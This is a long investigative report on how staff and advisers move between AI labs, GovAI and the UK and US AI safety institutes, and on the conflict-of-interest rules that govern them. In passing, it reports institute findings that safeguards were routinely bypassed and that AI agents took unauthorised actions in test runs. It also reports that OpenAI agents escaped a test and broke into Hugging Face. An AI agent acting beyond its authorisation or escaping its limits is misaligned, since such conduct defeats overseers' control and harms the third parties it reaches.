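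GovAI refuses money from the labs but still works with them. Its researchers comment on the labs' safety frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out which risks it will not accept. In a 2025 paper, GovAI researchers criticised approaches that let a company lower its safeguards because a competitor had released a model without them. Anthropic adopted reasoning related to those approaches the next year, when it dropped its promise to pause. GovAI published the paper while a foundation with a large stake in Anthropic was partly funding it, though one critical paper cannot clear an institute of favouritism.

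### RAND, Open Philanthropy and Whitehall

Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power behind AI, moved from GovAI to RAND. GovAI lists him as an associate information scientist there and a professor at RAND's graduate school, and still counts him as an adjunct fellow. People who leave GovAI often keep a similar tie. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI before working at OpenAI and then UK AISI, is an affiliate, as is Michael Aird, the AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, one of GovAI's funders. GovAI's recusal rule would exclude Aird from GovAI's decisions about Longview, but it doesn't cover Longview's decisions about GovAI, which only Longview can exclude him from.

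Ryan Fugate made the most direct move between GovAI and its main funder. He was GovAI's director of operations until he joined Open Philanthropy in June 2025 as chief of staff for AI governance and policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ryan Fugate*. Good Ventures dates the $2.8 million grant to GovAI to the same month. The timing does not show that he had any part in the grant, because Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI for years and a grant of that size usually takes more than a few weeks to arrange. A new employee in that position should stay out of grants to his old employer, and he may well have done so. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Open Philanthropy has generally not published such relationships since 2017.

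GovAI also lends researchers to governments. In 2025 it increased the number of staff it sent, full-time or part-time, to bodies including the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses UK AISI, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Two of them supported the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI did not name the people it lent or explain who paid them. This matters because, like the staff on loan to the White House, they could expect to return to the organisation that lent them. The loans probably help officials who are short of specialists, and GovAI could publish each person's name, team and source of pay with little effort.

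People have also moved from AI companies to GovAI. Two of the four members of GovAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were directors of OpenAI when its board dismissed Sam Altman. Toner is now CSET's interim executive director.

### What the fellowship records show

Individual moves are hard to generalise from. In 2026 one researcher tried to get a broader picture by checking by hand the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, 118 of them at GovAI. Of the 647, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other such fellowship, about the same share as among GovAI's alumni (20.3 per cent).

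The researcher also counted people who had moved directly between programmes, in either direction. GovAI had 13 such links with ERA, a Cambridge fellowship on the risks of AI; nine with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; and seven with the Talos Network, which prepares people for policy jobs in Europe. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* gives the example of a woman who went from ERA to a year as a GovAI research scholar and then to AI governance work at Microsoft.

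These link counts look too high. The three totals add up to 29, but only 24 of the 118 GovAI alumni had done another fellowship. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had 12 alumni in the data, and only four of them had a second fellowship, so its nine links with GovAI are hard to explain unless the researcher counted some people twice, once from each programme's list. The ranking of GovAI's partners may still be right.

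Nearly four in five people had done only one of these fellowships, and about one in eight had done another one before. This is some evidence against the idea that the same few people pass through every programme and pick up the same opinions each time. However, the figures may miss some earlier fellowships, because people are less likely to list a minor early programme on LinkedIn than a well-known one.

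The researcher's estimate that about 80 per cent of the alumni still work in AI safety is much less reliable. It relied partly on AI tools to extract the data and partly on personal judgement about which jobs counted. The researcher called it directional and thought that the profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to mention an AI fellowship, so the missing alumni probably stayed at a lower rate. If the profiles covered a third of the alumni, the true figure would be 27 per cent if none of the others had stayed and 93 per cent if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the data rule out little between them.

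GovAI reports that about 60 per cent of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The rest are mostly in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields. GovAI counts technical AI safety among the other fields, so the 60 and 80 per cent figures could both be correct.

As with Horizon's figures, neither number shows how many fellows would have found such jobs anyway, and GovAI had more than 200 applicants for each fellowship place in 2025. GovAI recently built its first full database of alumni careers. It presumably also knows whom it rejected, so it could compare its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The large number of applicants also weakens the old defence that hardly anyone outside the network was qualified. By 2025 thousands of people wanted to learn the work, and a few programmes with overlapping funders had a large influence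 on which of them could.

### The 24 authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that governments would have to regulate the most capable AI models because the companies' own rules would probably not be enough. Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI, and the paper took a bolder position than GovAI had before. In late 2021, GovAI's staff had described its policy work as cautious and said that it seldom judged whether there should be more regulation or less.

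The authors gave these employers:

| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield (also University of Toronto), and Yonadav Shavit of Harvard as a contractor |
| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart, Lewis Ho |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz |
| Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere | Sara Hooker |
| GovAI | Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek, Jonas Schuett, Robert Trager (all but Schuett with a second post elsewhere) |
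| Akin Gump, a law firm | Alan Hayes, Kevin Wolf |
| Other think tanks, nonprofits and universities | Jess Whittlestone, Shahar Avin, Justin Bullock, Duncan Cass-Beggs, Ben Chang, Tantum Collins, Tim Fist, Noam Kolt, Divya Siddarth |

Companies that build AI models therefore employed or paid nine of the 24 authors. None of the authors was from Anthropic, but they thanked its co-founder Jack Clark for feedback. They also thanked Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, Helen Toner, Dafoe and Heim. Not every author endorsed every claim, and none committed an employer to anything.

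One co-author later told a reader that the paper's main value was in bringing together people from many organisations to argue for regulation. The co-author accepted that having so many contributors tends to weaken a paper's recommendations, but worried that people would suspect AI companies' motives if they called loudly for rules on their own. A sceptic could reply that a broad list of authors makes a company's preferences look like a consensus. The paper did publicly list its authors and their employers, though, while the 2023 executive order gave readers no such list.

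Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argued that these abilities might appear unexpectedly, that developers could not reliably prevent misuse, and that others might copy or steal the models. They proposed that governments support expert bodies to write safety standards, require developers to register and report on their work, and ensure that developers follow the standards. Governments could enforce the standards through fines from a supervisory authority, or by requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely and perhaps to develop one at all. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest work, where other approaches looked inadequate, and said that requiring them for the models of 2023 might be excessive.

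### How a compute threshold became law

A law on frontier models needs a way to tell which models it covers, ideally before a company builds them. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues considered several options and recommended none. The simplest was a compute threshold, which would cover any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. They gave 10²⁶ operations, a hundred trillion trillion, as an example. A developer can work out the number in advance. That much computing would have cost roughly $100 million or more, and anyone able to pay for it can also afford to comply with rules. The drawback is that methods improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year.

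| Date | Measure | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developers report training and safety tests to the government; revoked January 2025 |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶, and a training cost above $100 million | None; the governor vetoed it |
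| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties to California's |

A device this group discussed in print soon became an ordinary part of AI law, with the same number in most of the American versions. This sequence does not show that the order's drafters took the number from the paper. Anderljung and colleagues revised the paper several times, and the revision of 7 November 2023, which includes the figure, came out a week after President Biden signed the order. The figure could be proof of influence only if it also appears in the July version.

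Even then, different people could have reached 10²⁶ separately. It is a round number, and Anderljung and colleagues estimated that it was probably more than anyone had yet used to train a model. An official who wanted to exempt every existing model but cover the next generation would have arrived at a similar figure. The general idea also had other supporters, including Jason Matheny of RAND, whom Anderljung and colleagues quote as wanting the government to control the sharing of models "above a certain size". RAND staff helped to draft the section of the order that contains the threshold, which is a more direct link to the text than any from GovAI.

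The European threshold is ten times lower, so the EU did not simply copy the number. Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice, which explains how companies can meet their duties for the riskiest models. But he and his colleagues wrote the code after the Act had set its threshold, so his appointment is better evidence that the EU wanted his expertise than that he had shaped the law.

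It is even harder to establish that staff movement caused the threshold. *Frontier AI regulation* was on OpenAI's website from 6 July 2023, so an official who had never met any of the authors could have read it there. Establishing the link would require evidence that someone who had worked on the paper went on to work on the order, and drafts or emails showing that person proposing the number. Heim moved from GovAI to RAND, but that would matter here only if he reached RAND before the order, and GovAI's listing gives no date for his move.

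Earlier moves may explain how the paper came about. Leung helped run GovAI before she went to OpenAI, and she and Anderljung were both among the paper's lead authors. But people in the same small field often write together without any of them having moved, so this is only a plausible guess.

### Licences and incumbents

The objection that licences would entrench the leading companies was stronger against this paper because of who employed its authors. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licences could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and wrote that governments should act against this when they design the rules. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and a clear exemption for models below a threshold such as 10²⁶, so that academics and small firms would know the rules did not apply to them.

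The exemption is their best answer, but a fixed threshold would cover more companies as computing got cheaper. The paper's main concern was the opposite, that better methods would let dangerous models fall below the threshold, and it suggested that the threshold might be lowered over time. That would bring in small developers faster. Another option in the paper, regulating only models more capable than the best one already shown to be safe, would help small developers, but the paper acknowledged that it is hard to tell in advance which models those will be. California's SB 53 took a simpler approach and kept its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

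None of the measures in the table requires a licence. Governments adopted the paper's milder proposals for standards and reporting but not its licensing proposal, which would have helped incumbents most. The paper's hedged wording gives little reason to think the labs' employees were promoting licences to benefit their employers, and if they were, they failed.

The authors also warned of regulatory capture, since rules written with companies' expertise might favour industry. They suggested independent advice and cooling-off periods for departing regulators. They added that an agency with too little expertise would be easier to capture, because it could not check what companies told it. Cooling-off periods would have made it harder to recruit that expertise, because a government job would have been less attractive to experts who could not go back to the labs afterwards.

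## The UK AI Security Institute: recruits from the labs and advisers who left for them

In the summer that *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, the British government was already hiring the kind of experts the paper called for. Some came from the companies whose models they would test, and the government handled their conflicts of interest case by case. Three years later, Anthropic employed the prime minister who had founded the resulting institute, his former chief of staff and one of the institute's early advisers. By then a parliamentary committee was asking how the government had cleared the adviser's move.

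### The 2023 taskforce

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge of the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after large general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce had an initial £100 million and the same freedom to act quickly as the team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models.

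Hogarth wrote in September that year that the department had only one full-time researcher with frontier AI experience when he arrived. He recruited from universities, companies and nonprofits, and set up an advisory board that included the head of GCHQ, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who was also a trustee of Anthropic that year.

The government could not match the companies' pay. UK AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, including an allowance on top of normal civil service pay. A leading lab may pay a senior researcher several times as much, partly in shares. The institute could offer public service, influence over ministers and, because the companies had promised access, a chance to study unreleased models from several labs.

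The institute needed people who had worked with such models because they are hard to test. A model that fails a dangerous task may only need better instructions, more attempts or the right software tools, so a tester who stops too soon may wrongly report that it is safe. People from the labs also know what to ask a company for, such as a version of the model without its safeguards.

### Hogarth's investments

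Hogarth had invested in over 40 startups, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) names the four that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, the image-generator company Stability AI, and two smaller AI safety and security firms, Conjecture and Lakera.

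He gave up his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that works for the government, though the department did not consider the company within the taskforce's scope. He arranged not to gain personally from his shares in Stability AI.

Unusually, Hogarth agreed to sell the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, however much they had risen by the time of the sale. Officials who sell shares normally keep any profit up to the day of sale, including profit from decisions they made in office. The arrangement probably cost him a great deal, since investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in 2023, a tiny fraction of what it was worth when it listed. The register does not give the size of his holdings, the dates of the sales or the names of the buyers, who would have kept any rise since June.

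As chair, Hogarth remained a partner at the venture capital firm Plural and carried on with its normal business. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and out of government purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest. He also promised not to pass on non-public information he learned in the role, a promise that outsiders cannot easily check, unlike a sale of shares.

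Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and investor who became the institute's vice-chair, had ties to Hogarth's businesses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists an investment in a Plural fund and shares in Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that Hogarth chairs. It also lists a family member who was a research scholar at GovAI and had been seconded to the department. These ties matter because Clifford was among the people best placed to question Hogarth's judgement, though none of them was secret or improper.

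### Leung's route to Downing Street

Jade Leung, who had moved from GovAI to OpenAI, joined the taskforce in autumn 2023. She was a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had come out a few months earlier. She became the institute's chief technology officer, and in 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser after Clifford stepped down.

A Conservative government recruited Leung and a Labour one promoted her, which suggests that ministers of both parties valued her knowledge and makes political patronage an unlikely explanation for her appointments. Anyone in government who had read the paper knew that she favoured outside standards and checks. Critics who think the institute began with a settled view of AI risk can fairly point to her opinions, but she held them before she joined.

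Less is public about the investments of the full-time staff who run the tests. Any OpenAI shares that Leung kept would have created a conflict of interest, but departments do not generally publish civil servants' shareholdings. The government did publish the interests of Hogarth and Clifford, who worked part-time, because ministers had appointed them to public roles.

### What Irving brought from DeepMind

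Geoffrey Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. At OpenAI in 2018, he, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people could supervise very capable AI systems by having the systems debate each other. He left DeepMind to become a research director at the institute, officially started in April 2024, and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), which he wrote shortly before he was due to leave, he called working at the institute his favourite job to date.

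At first, about four-fifths of his technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. By the end, about four-fifths of it was spread across most of the institute's research teams. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical details in the Seoul commitments, the voluntary promises on severe risks that AI companies made in May 2024. Few civil servants could have done that, but he had recently left Google DeepMind and was helping to word a promise that Google would make. British cooling-off rules cover only people who leave government.

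The institute also began research on AI control, which means limiting the harm a system could do even if it tried to cause harm. No developer had such defences at the time, so staff had to simulate them and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun using monitors to check what their systems do. Irving welcomed the change but did not claim that the institute had caused it.

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed that most of the research worth doing fitted better inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take" and attributes it, "uncharitably", to his "AI lab blinders". Some work does go more smoothly inside a company, such as experiments that need full access to the inner workings of the best models, and people who do that work can easily come to think it is the important part. Irving added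 that cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink" also keep the companies' safety research within a fairly narrow range.

His account is better evidence of shared assumptions than most of what critics have produced, because he was describing himself and his former colleagues. A chief scientist who shared a lab's idea of useful research could have steered the whole institute towards it without making a decision about DeepMind.

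However, the same account shows that Irving lost some assumptions after he moved. The change may not go very deep, since it concerned how and where to make AI safe, and he still thought the risks were serious. He praised the institute as "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously", though a sceptic could see that uniformity as a problem. He also had reasons to stress the value of independent research, since he was about to start a nonprofit that would do some, and to speak well of the institute, since he was looking for a successor and would remain an adviser. If the nonprofit ever applies to the institute for money, he will need to stay out of the decision on both sides.

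### What the institute published about the labs

Hogarth's arrangement and Irving's account describe the people. The institute's findings are a more direct test of whether their pasts made them lenient.

In May 2024 the institute reported that users could easily get around the safeguards of five leading models, which it did not name. In its December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI, the institute said its staff had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

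In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had acted without authorisation in its own test runs. It counted 19 such actions in 122 runs, 17 by an Anthropic model and two by an OpenAI model. If each happened in a separate run, that is about one run in six. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as answer questions.

The split does not show that Anthropic's model was more prone to such behaviour than OpenAI's, because the counts also depend on how many runs each model had, what tasks it was doing and what tools it could use. But the institute published a count that looked much worse for Anthropic than for OpenAI when Anthropic had ties to more of the institute's founders and advisers. Sunak was on Anthropic's payroll, and officials had known since 31 July that Clifford intended to join the company. If these ties had made the institute protective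 of Anthropic, it would probably have left out the split between companies.

The finding also reflected badly on the institute, which was running the agents, so the institute deserves more credit for publishing it. But publishing had become easier by then. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. After that, a report of smaller lapses was unlikely to shock anybody or lose a company many customers.

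It remains weak evidence for choosing between the other two readings, since a report of danger fits both. A reassuring result in the December 2025 report is more useful. The report said that getting past one model's biological-misuse safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort as getting past those of another model released six months earlier. A group determined to make AI look as dangerous as possible would have had little reason to include that figure.

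None of this removes the institute's dependence on the companies. It cannot require them to provide their models, so a company that disliked a report could offer less testing time before the next release, or no early access at all. The relationship with Anthropic is especially close. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's job there describes a non-binding agreement from February 2025. Anthropic and the government agreed to explore using Claude in public services, and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on evaluating AI capabilities and security risks. That July, Anthropic and Amazon were among the partners in a new research project on safeguarding AI. The institute therefore tests a company that is also its research partner and a possible supplier to the rest of the government.

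Dependence of this kind would mostly affect what the public does not see, such as a question the testers never asked or a result they gave only to the company. Irving wrote that the institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos model were widely picked up in the British and other governments, and that a lot of its other activity happens behind the scenes. Confidentiality may be a condition of access, and sometimes it is plainly sensible, since a published flaw can help attackers. But it means the published findings can show that the institute is willing to embarrass a lab without showing how often it chose not to.

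### Sunak at Anthropic and Microsoft

Sunak left office in July 2024. In 2025 he asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then reviewed jobs that former ministers wanted to take, about paid part-time posts as a senior adviser to Anthropic and to Microsoft. He said he would give his pay from both to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had founded.

ACOBA found no sign that Sunak's job at Anthropic was a reward. He had led the push for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and had announced the institute, but he had made no decision specific to Anthropic. He had met its chief executive once, at a round table in May 2023. Anthropic approached him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. He told the committee that his background in finance and technology, more than his time in office, made him a natural fit.

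His dealings with Microsoft had been closer. He had announced its £2.5 billion investment in Britain in 2023, and the company earns well over £1 billion a year from the public sector. But ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft post noted that a competition law passed under his government could hurt the company.

The committee was more worried about access. It reasoned that people would see any contact Sunak initiated with the government on either company's behalf as lobbying. For two years after leaving office, he was therefore not to initiate such contact, lobby, or advise on government contracts. He could advise the companies only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, provided this did not conflict with his time as prime minister. He was never to use privileged information.

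The two-year limits ran from when he left office, not from when he took the jobs. They ended in July 2026, only about nine months after ACOBA published its advice in October 2025. The advice about privileged information has no end date, and Parliament separately forbids its members to lobby for pay.

Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, leads external affairs at Anthropic. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* reported that ACOBA imposed a two-year lobbying ban on him too. It argued that companies make such hires for an understanding of how governments think as well as for access, because governments are still writing the rules for those companies. That is probably right, and a lobbying ban does not stop a company from using that understanding.

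### The rules on jobs after office

The Business Appointment Rules are meant partly to prevent the suspicion that a job is a reward for past favours. ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025. Its successors took over the same rules, so the main change was who applies them.

| Who is leaving | Who judges the new job | How long the rules last |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, Sir Laurie Magnus | Two years |
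| The most senior civil servants and special advisers | The Civil Service Commission | Two years |
| Other civil servants, including temporary ones | Usually their own department | One or two years, depending on seniority |
| Consultants | Their firm, under its own code and its contract with the department | Set by the contract |
| Advisers whom ministers appoint directly | Apparently nobody under these rules | Set by the terms of the appointment |

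The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) says that departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves. So a tester who leaves UK AISI for a lab would usually need permission from their department, with no independent body involved.

The rules are also weak. ACOBA's advice had no basis in law, and its former chairman, Lord Pickles, called it "toothless", according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*. The government did not change the rules when it closed the committee, though it asked the Civil Service Commission to review the rules for officials.

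Advisers like Clifford seem to fall outside the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025). The rules cover the civil service, including special advisers, who are political appointees with civil service contracts. For senior staff, they apply for two years from the last day of paid civil service employment, which an unpaid adviser never had. Someone whom a minister appoints directly to a short advisory role instead follows a code for members of public boards and owes the government confidentiality, according to the UK government's *Direct appointments* (2022). Clifford's published terms cite that code and do not mention the Business Appointment Rules.

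His terms as the prime minister's adviser barred him from making new investments in AI companies and from taking part in any public purchasing decisions. For ten weeks after the post ended, he could not take part in investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the venture firm he co-founded, or advise the AI companies it had backed. The terms did not bar him from later working for an AI company, though he agreed to discuss with the department any sensitive information he still held when he left.

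### Clifford's five days

Clifford was the prime minister's representative to the 2023 summit, wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025. He was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, much of it related to AI.

On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would lead its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to continue chairing ARIA. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from anything involving the company, and that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to the arrangement. It added that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided what to buy and which projects to fund (Figueiredo 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

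Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" two days later. In her letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked how the government had assessed the conflict and what would protect commercial information. She also asked whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to resolve.

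Clifford decided on 6 September to step down from ARIA and announced it the next day. He wrote that he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from ARIA’s incredible work". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) noted that both versions fit the same facts. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

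The science minister, Chris McDonald, answered some of them on 18 September. McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had learned of the job on 31 July, assessed the conflict under the code for board members and agreed safeguards in August. The safeguards included recusal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and measures to keep it from profiting from what Clifford learned at ARIA. The government had therefore considered the conflict for weeks and judged that one person could do both jobs.

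McDonald let Clifford stay as interim chair until 6 November, under terms that look tougher than those he described from August. ARIA could make no partnerships with Anthropic during that time and had to report every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. If the government thought these terms necessary for a chair serving only two more months, it is hard to see why weaker ones would have been enough for a chair who meant to stay. McDonald expressed confidence in the new terms but asked officials to look at ways of strengthening the process. He did not say whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

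Neither letter mentions UK AISI's advisory board. In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed Clifford as a current member. If he was still a member in the summer of 2026, he was advising a body that tested Anthropic's models while he arranged to work for Anthropic. Knowing when he left the board and when he first held talks with the company would settle whether there was a problem.

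openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* objected to the move itself, describing a "brain drain" from public life to the labs and calling its effect a soft but insidious corruption. Clifford's explanation, quoted in The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, was that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for a say in them. He may well believe this, and he had every right to change jobs. Resigning from ARIA resolved the conflict between the two posts, but he kept the knowledge and contacts he had gained as an adviser in Downing Street.

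ACOBA had barred Sunak and Booth-Smith from lobbying the British government for two years after they left it. The same rule did not apply to Clifford. He had left his Downing Street post the year before he took a job whose purpose was to deal with governments, including Britain's. If the rule had applied to him, it would still have been in force when he took the job.

The Civil Service Commission opened a consultation on changing the rules in June 2026, and in July the Ethics and Integrity Commission said the government should explore sanctions for people who break them, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). Tougher penalties would not affect people the rules do not cover. Extending the full rules to every outside adviser might deter people with careers in the industry, who are often the ones ministers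 want. A two-year ban only on lobbying would restrict them much less. Under such a ban, Clifford could still have joined Anthropic, but someone else would have had to handle its relations with the British government.

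## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) relied less on frontier labs for its leaders than the British institute, which recruited several of its senior people from them. Judging by the careers described in FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, Paul Christiano was the only one of US AISI's seven leaders in the spring of 2024 who had worked at a frontier lab. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on economic policy in the White House. The others came from universities, the White House and the Commerce Department, whose National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the institute. Two years later, the department reportedly dropped a new director because of his last employer.

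### The reported revolt over Christiano

Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. After leaving in 2021, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose programme for testing companies' models later became the independent evaluator METR. The institute was supposed to build similar testing capacity within government. He gave up his seat as an Anthropic trustee to become the institute's head of AI safety.

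In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's appointment to the institute, which the Commerce Department announced a month later. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the distant future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said the department had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone.

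The evidence that NIST scientists threatened to resign over the appointment was thin. VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", whom it did not name or identify as NIST employees. It quoted no scientist who had threatened to leave and gave no number. Kelly, Christiano and the commerce secretary, Raimondo, had not replied when it published. A month later, a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* called the staff opposition "rumors" and traced it to the same article. Later retellings therefore add no evidence beyond VentureBeat's sources, and no NIST scientist is publicly known to have resigned over the appointment. The story could still be true, since staff have good reason to stay anonymous when criticising an appointment made by the secretary they work for.

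Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said on the record that he thought Christiano was "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, as President Biden's executive order had told NIST to do. But he also understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive. They had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", and the institute was to test general-purpose models for hypothetical risks. This worry is more about shared assumptions than money. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe will probably choose different tests from someone who has spent a career measuring errors in existing products.

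Critics also complained about procedure. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had criticised NIST for failing to announce a competition for research grants connected to the institute. One possible recipient was RAND, led by Jason Matheny, who had been an Anthropic trustee that year, as had Christiano. Kaushik defended the speed of Christiano's hiring, writing that people should celebrate if the department could hire someone quickly, because the order's deadlines required it.

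The institute's published work offers some evidence about whether staff ties made it lenient. In November 2024 the American and British institutes released a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American institute reported that publicly known tricks had usually got past the model's safeguards. Christiano had left Anthropic's Trust only seven months earlier. Federal ethics rules normally keep new officials out of matters involving an organisation they served in the past year, unless the agency authorises them to take part, so he may have had no role in the result. But it shows that an office with a recent Anthropic trustee among its leaders was willing to publish an awkward finding about Anthropic.

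### Kelly's departure and a change of name

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. Fortune (2025) warned that month that layoffs might end the institute, because most of its staff were still on probation. It survived, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI. He criticized the old approach, saying "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

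Anthropic hired Kelly in 2025 to lead its beneficial deployments work, which promotes the use of Claude in areas such as education and health. As the institute's director, she had overseen the agreements, announced in August 2024, that gave it access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Her office then published the unflattering test of Claude, which is hard to reconcile with her courting the company. As with Tarun Chhabra, there is no public evidence that she discussed a job with the company while in office, but the date of her first talks is not public.

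Her move is also a poor example of scarce technical skill returning to industry, because she had never been an AI researcher. Anthropic gained someone who had run a new public body and knew how officials think about AI. The department was slow to find a lasting successor. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Austin Marin spoke as acting director on a panel with representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

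### Collin Burns, chosen and dropped

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns as director. He had been a researcher at OpenAI, where he studied whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one, and then at Anthropic. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall.

Officials gave no real reason for the change. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership.

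The best-known explanation is that the department pulled Burns from the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, as Financial Express reported, citing the Washington Post. By then Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a supply-chain risk in the dispute over military uses of its technology. The timing makes this explanation plausible, but no official has confirmed it on the record.

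The accounts also differ on whether Burns ever held the post. Mitchell wrote that he was still going through the hiring formalities, and corrected an earlier version that described him as leaving CAISI. NDTV wrote that he left less than a week after taking office, while the Associated Press wrote that the director "was hired and then fired within days". By any of these accounts, he was there too briefly for anyone to judge him by his decisions.

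If the press reports are right, the White House had identified a real conflict of interest. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and any Anthropic shares Burns had kept would have been hard to sell before the company listed in November. He could have recused himself from matters involving Anthropic and still worked on those involving OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, whose models CAISI also tests. That might have seemed manageable in April, but by June it would have kept the director out of CAISI's most urgent business, which concerned Anthropic.

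But nobody reported any objection to Burns's time at OpenAI, and Christiano, who had ties to both labs, remained at CAISI as a senior technical adviser. So even on the press account, the department dropped Burns over his connection to a company that the administration was fighting, whereas a rule against conflicts of interest would have applied to friendly and unfriendly labs alike.

### Chris Fall's three months

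Fall's background might have appealed to critics of the labs, since no published account of his career mentions a job at an AI company. He held a doctorate in neuroscience, had worked at the Office of Naval Research for more than seven years, and had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about their ability to attack computer systems. Financial Express, citing Politico, reported that Fall was behind the talks with senior Anthropic executives on restoring access. The department lifted the controls after two or three weeks. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had "tested both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

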